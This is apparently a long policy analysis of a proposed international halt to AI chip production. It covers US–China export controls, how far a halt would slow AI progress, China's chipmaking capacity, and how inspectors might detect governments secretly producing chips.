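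Beijing also has reason to doubt that Washington would carry it out. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts. China can restrict its exports of critical minerals, and in April 2026 it combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers into one legal framework.

The most serious problem is what to offer China for signing. In a slowdown, or under MIRI's monitored production, Washington could let China buy more chips. If all AI chip production stopped, there would be no new chips to buy. Washington could still relax its controls on chipmaking equipment, but a government planning to cheat would want that equipment for its own fabs. Throttling is therefore a much better bargaining tool for a slowdown than for a complete halt.

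### Leverage or a trap

Supporters of export controls argue that the United States already has leverage over China and should not give it up before a treaty. They think China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race, and that the controls make this more likely. They also argue that most of the diplomatic damage is already done, because the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022, and that lifting the controls now would strengthen China without winning back much trust.

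Critics reply that China has very little trust in Washington, even though Washington has plenty of leverage. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed export controls to obtain a pause, so Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back and suspects that any proposed limit has the same purpose. Jake Sullivan, who defended the controls, found this suspicion natural. Benson and Linafelter object for a different reason. They argue that a country has power over others only while they depend on its products, so restricting exports reduces its influence.

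Washington's rules on the H200 suggest that it has not been using the controls to seek a pause. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China for 15% of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). For the more powerful H200, it added conditions to the 25% levy that Trump announced in December. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) explains that Washington reviews each sale separately, limits sales to China to 50% of the amount sold to American customers, and requires checks on buyers to prevent military use. The chips must also pass through American territory for testing.

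By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. If all ten had bought their full allowance, China's computing power would have grown by about a quarter, assuming that China has 15% of the world's total. In November Washington moved to restrict other routes to American chips. According to GZERO Media, a new rule targets overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

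A government that wanted to trade its export controls for a pause would tell China how to get them lifted. Washington has mostly asked for money instead. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* reports that controls on advanced chips were not even on the agenda in September. It argues that neither government will bargain over AI because both think it determines their relative power. So far, the record supports the critics. But a future president who wanted a halt could still offer to relax the controls, and would have less to offer if they were already gone.

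More alarm could also lead Washington to tighten its controls. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that if AI was accelerating towards superintelligence, the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings replied in February that progress had reached a plateau, so it made sense to loosen them. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos that spring badly weakened this reply. If the American government became frightened of superintelligence, it might well follow Sullivan's advice before trying diplomacy, and so confirm Beijing's suspicions.

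### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile been organising its allies to strengthen the supply chain that a halt would shut down. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the materials, factories and energy that AI needs. Its founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". When 35 countries signed a related declaration in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

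On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including the means of producing them, and to diversify their supply chains. They also plan working groups on AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation and security. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

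The declaration does not oblige anyone to build fabs or sell chips, so it is not a serious legal obstacle to a halt. But it shows that Washington has encouraged the chipmaking states to invest in a secure supply of AI chips, and for a halt it would have to persuade them to give up much of the return. Its treatment of Singapore will not make that easier. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day Washington named it as one of five countries with a higher than normal risk of diverting chips.

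Some of the partnership's work could still help inspectors enforce a halt. Members intend to share information about weak points in their supply chains, Business Today reports, and Helberg has announced a system for verifying shipments of valuable AI products through Panama. Inspectors would need similar records to trace HBM and chipmaking equipment.

Taiwan did not sign the declaration in November, but Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as a participant alongside 24 countries and the European Union. That loose arrangement might be a model for including Taiwan in a halt without calling it a state. China would be much harder to include. When asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA.

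## How much a production halt would slow AI

If all these governments agreed and every fab stopped making AI chips tomorrow, new chips would keep arriving for about four months while packaging plants used up the processors they had. At the recent rate of growth, those deliveries would add about a third to the world's stock of AI chips. After that, developers would have to rely on the chips they had and on better ways of using them.

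### The chips already in service

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents counts the chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, because data centres take time to install new chips. The stock is now much larger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, 20 million would become about 32 million by the middle of 2026 and 52 million by the end of the year. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, a tenth of what all chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

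These numbers are rough because H100-equivalents are based on chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which real programs rarely reach, and because most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

Since 2022, 72% of this computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI worked out the shares from customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

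The American lead is about seven to one on these figures, compared with five to one on MUFG's, so it would be harder to persuade Beijing to accept a freeze. China's chips would also be harder to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

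Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Chip production now limits how fast companies can expand, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Companies therefore have few spare chips, so a halt would affect them as soon as the last deliveries arrived.

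### How long the chips would last

Engineers disagree about how long AI chips last. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This matters little while the stock is growing this fast, but it would matter a lot in a long halt.

Some of the best public evidence on how often AI chips fail comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, and over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times. If each fault had ruined a chip, about 9% of chips would fail each year, and half the stock would be gone after seven years. The true rate is probably lower, since engineers can fix some faults by repairing or restarting the machine.

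Owners also retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. During a halt they would have nothing newer to buy, so they would run the old chips longer and strip broken machines for parts.

Even if every chip failed at exactly five years old, total computing power would shrink slowly at first. It has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so about 85% of it is less than two years old. Only 15% would disappear in the first three years of a halt, and the rest in the next two. Chip failures would therefore do little to slow AI in a short halt but could slow it greatly in a long one.

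### A first calculation

Developers make better models by using more computation and by using it more efficiently. Multiplying the amount of computation by its efficiency gives "effective computation". For example, a developer with twice as many chips who needs half as much computation for the same result has four times the effective computation.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective computation, the product of the two, grows fifteenfold a year. If training computation were frozen, effective computation would grow only threefold a year.

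AI would not become five times slower to improve, though. Models have tended to improve by roughly similar steps each time effective computation multiplies by the same amount, so a fair comparison uses logarithms. If *g* is the yearly growth in training computation and *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency, then:

slowdown = log(*g* × *a*) / log(*a*)

If computation grows fivefold a year (*g* = 5) and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (*a* = 3), stopping the growth in computation would slow progress by a factor of log 15 / log 3, or about 2.5. A thousandfold increase in effective computation would take about 6.3 years instead of 2.6.

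### How fast algorithms improve

The answer depends heavily on *a*, which is hard to measure. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the interval could be as short as five months or as long as 14. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. A halt would slow progress by a factor of 3.7 if the gain is 1.8 times a year, and by a factor of 2 if it is 5.3.

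More recent models may have improved faster. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he found the model that had reached it with the least computation, and he concluded that the computation needed was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He warned that this was a quick analysis and might contain major mistakes.

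The table shows what each rate of efficiency gain would mean, with training computation growing fivefold a year in every case. A sixfold gain is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective computation before the halt | Slowdown | Progress in a ten-year halt, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 2.5 times | 4.1 |
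| 6 times | 30 times | 1.9 times | 5.3 |
| 16 times | 80 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 |
| 60 times | 300 times | 1.4 times | 7.2 |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a halt to chipmaking achieves.

Scher's numbers probably overstate progress during a halt, because he measured how efficiently developers could catch up with a level that someone had already reached. Developers often catch up by training a small model on a larger one's answers, which helps followers much more than the leader, who has no better model to copy. Ho and colleagues' estimate could be too low because their data end in 2023, before developers made large gains by using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A value between 3 and 16 seems reasonable, which would put the slowdown between 1.6 and 2.5.

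One commenter in an online discussion of a hardware pause guessed that ending all processor production would make the time to superhuman AI 1.3 to 3 times as long, adding at most a few years. The table's figures fall within that range, but in the simple model, efficiency would have to improve more than 200-fold a year for the factor to be as low as 1.3.

The length of the delay would also depend on how far away superintelligence was when the halt began. If it were three years away at the old pace, slowing progress by a factor of 2.5 would delay it by four and a half years, and slowing progress by a factor of 1.6 would delay it by less than two. If it were one year away, the same halt would delay it by seven to 18 months.

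### What developers could do with a fixed stock

Training computation could keep growing after the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, because frontier developers use only part of that stock. The calculation assumes that both would stop together. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they took over every AI chip in the world, they would have five to seven times as much, equal to about a year of growth at the pace before the halt.

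AI developers could also shift more of their own chips to training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of models. If final training took a fifth of a developer's chips, the developer could make its final training runs five times larger by turning away all its customers and stopping its experiments. That would make up for another year of lost growth.

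No company would want to put training ahead of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May. A halt would push the price up further and make customers more valuable. A government in an AI race would care less about customers and could order its companies to put training first. A production halt with no other limits might therefore hardly slow the largest training runs for the first year or two.

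Even without a halt, the old pace might not have lasted. If a few developers came to use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total, about 2.6 times a year instead of 5. A halt would then slow progress by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5, assuming efficiency gains of 3 times a year.

### When AI does the research

AI increasingly helps improve AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If this help doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. Progress with a frozen stock of chips would then be about 80% as fast as before the halt.

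The same agents would also have sped up progress without a halt. Effective computation would have grown 45-fold a year, and the halt would have slowed that growth by a factor of 1.7. The halt would have made a real difference, but a government that wanted AI to slow down from today's pace might still be disappointed.

AI agents also need chips, so their use cannot double every month for long on a fixed stock. Twelve doublings would multiply it by about 4,000. New hardware has so far made agents much cheaper to run. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, nearly twice as fast as ordinary computing capacity. Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, and the next generation should roughly double that. A halt would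 end these gains, and developers could then make agents cheaper only through software.

Human researchers would have a similar problem. They usually test an idea on small models and then check that it works on larger ones, and every year they have been able to run more and bigger tests. We can therefore infer little from past efficiency gains about what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. If the freeze halved the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.7 a year, and AI would advance about a fifth as fast as before.

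*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some reason to expect that a production halt would also reduce the gains from new algorithms. The researchers retrained small models without some of the main inventions of the past decade and found that most of these inventions saved surprisingly little computation. The largest saving came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it grew as models got larger. If future discoveries also save more in larger models, developers will gain less from them while they cannot build bigger models.

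Chinese developers, however, have about a seventh of America's computing power, yet David Sacks puts them only six to nine months behind. This suggests that a shortage of chips slows capable researchers much less than its size would imply. But Chinese developers may owe some of their progress to copying American models, and their stock of chips has kept growing, so their record does not show what would happen if everyone's stock stopped growing.

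Chip failures initially matter less than either of these effects. Losing 9% of chips a year would raise the slowdown from 2.5 to about 2.7.

### What happens when the halt ends

Some critics fear that a halt would create an overhang, meaning progress that builds up while production is stopped and arrives all at once when production resumes. AI might then advance more abruptly than without a halt, and people would have less time to notice a dangerous system before someone built a worse one.

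If governments stopped only production, developers would use each new algorithm as soon as they found it, so few unused advances would build up except ideas that work only at a larger scale. New chips would also take time to arrive. In the last year before a halt, fabs would have produced about 60% of the existing stock, measured in computing power. If they restarted five years later at the same level of spending, and chip designs had kept getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, the stock would grow to about 3.3 times its size in the first year. Epoch AI finds that it has grown at the same yearly rate since 2022. After a ten-year halt, the stock could grow to more than nine times its size in the first year, much faster than the recent rate.

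Harpaz, who proposed halting the production of chips for training, replies that governments could lift a halt gradually, allowing a few more chips each year and stopping again if something went wrong. This is a good answer if the governments still agree when the halt ends, but if it ends because their agreement broke down, each will want to get its fabs running at full speed first.

Limits on training with existing chips would create a larger overhang. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while the largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A government that left the agreement could make its training runs 500 times larger as soon as it had gathered enough chips. That increase would equal more than two years of progress at the pace before the agreement. Dismantling the chips would remove this danger, and replacing them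 with inference-only chips would reduce it.

### Limits on the chips that remain

A government that wanted to stop AI short of superintelligence would still have to limit training, despite the overhang. Without limits, developers could keep increasing their largest training runs for a year or two and keep improving their algorithms after that.

A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective over time. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's limit. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could match R1 without exceeding the limit after about 15 months, and match Grok 4 after less than six years. If efficiency grew 16-fold each year, they could match Grok 4 after a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and this would gradually affect smaller companies and universities.

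MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes slowing algorithmic progress as well, by restricting research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to report secret work. In the simple model, restricting research is the only measure that reduces *a*, but it is also the measure that advocates of a chip halt most hoped to avoid.

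If inspectors could reliably enforce a limit on training, halting chip production would do little more to hold back the largest runs. It would mainly limit governments that cheated. They would have fewer chips to train with, and their stock would shrink as chips wore out unless they could make their own. The halt would also keep the amount of computing power that inspectors must track from growing. If it instead keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, they will have nearly seven times as much to account for in two years.

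## How long before a holdout builds its own factories

During a production halt, the members' chips would slowly wear out, while a country outside the agreement could keep making new ones. China already makes AI chips and could continue making them if it refused to sign or later left. A rich country without advanced fabs would have to start almost from nothing. A government that signed and then cheated might already own the fabs it needed, but it would have to use them, or build another, without inspectors noticing.

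### What China can already make

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips with a process called N+3. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), whose longer wavelength produces coarser patterns. To make finer ones, it prints a single layer in several passes. Each extra pass slows production and adds another chance of error.

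Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In March 2026 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, examined a phone processor made with N+3. It concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process would not be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger and a larger share of them would fail.

Huawei has gone ahead with AI chips anyway, using smaller pieces of silicon. Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. A defect spoils only the piece it falls on, so smaller pieces waste less of the wafer. Huawei planned to make roughly 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SMIC still gets substantially fewer good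 chips from each wafer than TSMC does, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay for the waste, even if TechInsights is right that the process makes no commercial sense.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar share for 2026 and forecasts a drop to 2% in 2027.

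These percentages would matter little in a halt that China refused to join. Nvidia would make no chips, so Huawei would supply most of the world's new AI chips, adding to China's stock while everyone else's shrank. A year of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate would equal the computing power of almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s. China would need about 36 years at its present rate to match the whole American stock, or a little over four if it doubled its output every year, assuming the United States has 72% of the 52 million H100-equivalents likely to exist at the end of 2026.

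### Memory

Huawei could not easily double its output every year, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, about 430,000 of its 2026 chips use Samsung memory that it stockpiled before American controls tightened or smuggled in during 2025. It fitted the 750,000 chips of the 950PR version with slower memory, which is adequate for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's question. Only about 320,000 chips are 950DTs, which have faster memory and are therefore better suited to training. The Chinese companies CXMT and XMC can supply enough memory for 240,000 of those, and smugglers can supply the rest.

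A 950DT has about half the computing speed of an H100. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, China could therefore have equipped one cluster equal to about 120,000 H100s in 2026. Smuggled memory would also run out under a halt, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would stop making it for AI chips. But Chinese production is growing, and Epoch AI expects this to reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

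The supply of processors should be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and needs at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend processor pieces a month. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He was talking about the whole industry's customers, though, and in an emergency Beijing could give AI chips priority.

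### The machines China cannot yet replace

Chinese fabs have replaced many foreign tools for etching, measuring, coating and polishing wafers, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, but they still depend on foreign lithography. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the "most stubborn bottleneck". If the countries in a halt refused to sell or service DUV lithography machines, SMIC would have to maintain its existing ones itself, and it could not expand much until Chinese firms made good replacements.

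China has started making its own immersion chipmaking machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The machines need more testing, and JP Morgan analysts noted that making a handful is different from making machines that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. UBS expects China to reach high-volume production in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

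EUV is much harder. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000°C plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but by December it had not made a working chip. The team's main difficulty was the optics, because it could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

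Beijing's goal was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should be faster, because it knows the machine can work, has hired people who built it and has bought parts from older machines. But it is doubtful that China can be three or four times faster.

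In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The start-up Langdao Silex then showed a prototype light source at a Shanghai trade fair and said it was three to five years from commercial production. Its claimed power is just over 15 watts, and it has run for just over 100 hours without stopping. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods, as *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) explains.

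Korean specialists were unimpressed. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, who suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its export controls are futile. He said an earlier Chinese DUV machine had attracted a lot of attention, but years later he had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

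Huawei also hopes to do without smaller transistors by stacking circuits on top of one another. According to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*, the company says its chips will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but it has published no independent performance data. Epoch AI expects the first Huawei AI chip made this way in 2030.

### Comparing the estimates

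Outsiders disagree about the remaining gap partly because they measure different things. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, compared when SMIC and TSMC reached the seven-nanometre generation. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind. 何, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, cites both Liang's claim and analysts who think China will need its own EUV machines to stop relying on foreign technology.

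| Estimate from | What it measures | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, in 何 | How far Chinese AI chips lag | 2 |
| Epoch AI | How far Huawei's AI chips will lag Nvidia's, until at least 2030 | 3 to 4 |
| MERICS | How far SMIC lagged TSMC at seven nanometres | About 5 |
| Project insiders, in Reuters | From the 2025 prototype to its first working chips | About 5 |
| UBS, in TrendForce | Until China has an EUV machine | Probably more than 10 |
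| Korean specialists, in Jo | Until China has a commercially viable EUV machine | Probably more than 10 |
| Analysts, in 何 | Until China catches up with existing technology | 10 to 50 |

The two- to five-year figures measure China's lag behind companies that are still advancing. If those companies stopped, China could close the gap without speeding up its own progress. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its best chip by late 2028, which would still leave it about 40% slower than Nvidia's B300, a chip already on sale. At that pace, Huawei would match the B300 in 2029 or 2030 if it could get the machines and memory it needed during the halt.

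The estimates of ten years or more are for a machine that a chipmaker would buy. A government that wanted only one large cluster and did not care about the cost could use a much worse machine.

### How few wafers a cluster needs

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The processor in an H100 takes up about 814, so if none of the wafer were wasted, 86 would fit. Some space is lost because the processors are rectangular and the wafer is round. Engineers often estimate the number that fit with this formula, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one chip:

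chips per wafer = π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

With *d* = 300 and *A* = 814, the formula gives 63 processors per wafer. If we assume that 30% of them work, each wafer supplies about 19 good processors, and 100,000 take about 5,300 wafers. SMIC could start that many wafers in less than three days, although finishing them would take months. Even if only 5% of the processors worked, SMIC would need about 32,000 wafers, or roughly half a month's capacity.

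Smaller chips are more likely to be free of defects. If defects fall at random and 30% of large chips have none, about 55% of chips half the size will have none. Two of the smaller chips can do the work of one large chip, as in the Ascend 950, so the same wafer supplies roughly twice as much computing power.

The memory takes more wafers than the processors. An H100 carries five stacks of eight memory chips each, so 100,000 H100s need 4 million memory chips. Each chip is about 110 square millimetres, so roughly 580 fit on a wafer. If half of them ended up in a working stack, the memory would take about 14,000 wafers. Stacking is a large part of the difficulty, because one bad layer can ruin the other seven. If each layer succeeded 95% of the time, only about two-thirds of the stacks would work.

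The same arithmetic makes a weak EUV machine look more useful. ASML's newest machines print around 200 wafers an hour with light sources of roughly 500 watts. A machine with a 15-watt source might print six, which is too slow for any company to buy it. A five-nanometre process uses EUV for about 15 layers, so one such machine, running continuously, would take about 18 months to print those layers on 5,300 wafers. Three machines would take six months. But Langdao Silex has claimed only 100 hours of continuous running, and nobody in China has yet announced a working chip made with EUV. Brighter light would also not solve the problem of the mirrors.

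Making chips in volume is therefore a small hurdle once a process works. A holdout would spend most of its time getting the machines, raising the yield and learning to make the memory.

### Starting from little

The Japanese company Rapidus shows how fast a newcomer can move with plenty of help. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, backed its founding in August 2022. It aimed to make two-nanometre chips, although Japan's chipmakers had stopped at around 40 nanometres. IBM supplied the process and trained Rapidus's engineers in New York State. Japan's government had promised about 1.7 trillion yen (more than $11 billion) by 2025. Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023, received an EUV machine from ASML in December 2024, started a pilot line in April 2025 and announced its first working transistors that July. It planned mass production for 2027, five years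 after it was founded.

Experience does not greatly shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it had already been using the same process in Taiwan.

A holdout would have no help from IBM, ASML or TSMC, and it would lack the Japanese chemical and silicon companies that Rapidus had nearby. To make leading-edge chips, it would have to repeat China's effort, for which Beijing began aggressively recruiting foreign-trained specialists in 2019. Thousands of engineers now work on that project, and Reuters reports signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. A rich Gulf state could match the bonuses, but not the number of Chinese engineers or their domestic parts suppliers. Twenty years is a reasonable guess for how long a holdout would need, and it might never succeed.

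A holdout could start with less advanced chips. Nvidia's V100, a large AI chip from 2017, was about an eighth as fast as an H100, and TSMC made it without EUV. About 800,000 V100s could in principle match 100,000 H100s, though they would use more than three times as much electricity and be much harder to connect. A newcomer would need DUV machines, which can be bought second-hand. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment at auction in China as recently as October 2025. If China were also outside the agreement, it could sell its own machines once it had enough of them, which could let other countries follow sooner.

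### Watching the fabs

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated how ready various methods were for enforcing a halt. They saw no technical obstacle to spotting new fabs or confirming that a known one had shut down. They thought that controlling equipment and materials, and inspecting fabs that stayed open, would take significant effort. Their judgements are preliminary, and they did not test any of the methods on a real agreement, but events in the chip industry largely support these judgements.

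Satellites can find a large fab. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip plants linked to Huawei under construction in Shenzhen. Analysts look for very large, clean and heavily ventilated buildings with their own gas and water plants, but they cannot see what is made inside. They could also miss a small production line in an existing factory, just as outsiders apparently missed the EUV prototype, which nobody reported publicly for most of a year after it was finished.

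Electricity use is good evidence of whether a large fab has closed. Such a fab can use more than 100 megawatts day and night, so inspectors could check its power supply and look for waste heat. These checks would reveal little about which chips a running fab makes, because making phone chips and making AI chips take similar amounts of power. A secret production line could also be small. One that processed 5,300 wafers over a year would average about 440 a month, compared with tens of thousands at a large commercial fab, and might draw only a few megawatts.

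Records of equipment sales would partly make up for that weakness, since even a small line needs lithography machines. ASML knows where it delivered each of its EUV machines, and the machines need regular servicing and spare parts. But export controls have been evaded before. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines, used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, and sometimes bought through intermediaries that hid the final customer. Controls on materials would be even easier to evade, because ordinary chipmakers buy the same wafers and chemicals in enormous quantities.

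A signatory with working fabs could secretly make AI chips on a line meant for phone chips instead of building a new factory. SMIC's estimated capacity is about 720,000 advanced wafers a year, so diverting 5,300 wafers would take less than 1% of it, and the loss might pass as ordinary scrap. Inspectors who only counted wafers would probably miss it.

Resident inspectors could distinguish AI processors from phone processors by looking at the wafers. A wafer of phone processors holds several hundred small chips, while a wafer of large AI processors holds 63. Inspectors could also keep a register of masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, because a fab cannot print a design without them. A determined cheat could make unregistered masks and split an AI processor into small pieces that resembled phone chips. Those pieces would still need memory and packaging, and inspectors could catch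 the cheating at that stage.

Nobody has tried this kind of inspection in a fab. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium enrichment plants with cameras, seals and repeated visits, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants, whose owners also have trade secrets. These are good precedents for inspecting private factories, but a fab makes far more kinds of product than an enrichment plant, and its secrets are more valuable to a competitor.

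People inside the project might be the most reliable source. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and have strong precedents, while most of the technical methods they studied need years of development. The Shenzhen project partly supports this view. Its managers issued false identity papers, kept teams apart and restricted phones, yet at least two people talked to Reuters. But they did so roughly six years after the programme began, and a cheating government might need only two or three.

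Scher and Thiergart also advise inspectors to follow chips through the supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres, because training can be spread across many sites. That works well for chips from known fabs, but a secret fab would be outside the system from the start, so inspectors would never see its chips.

### How a coalition would deal with holdouts

Finding a foreign fab does not shut it down, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could still contain the countries that stayed out if it controlled most AI chips and the machines that make them. The team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, an outside country would find it "virtually impossible" to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

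Members would first try to persuade outsiders to join by offering supervised use of the coalition's data centres for approved purposes. Wealthier members would also help pay for monitoring. In addition to the ban on chip sales, members would refuse to import AI services from countries that stayed out, and could add wider sanctions. They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The Shenzhen project shows the value of that rule, since Reuters's sources say the project would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers.

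If a country still appeared to be building superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, it would destroy the project. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping neutralise its largest clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards.

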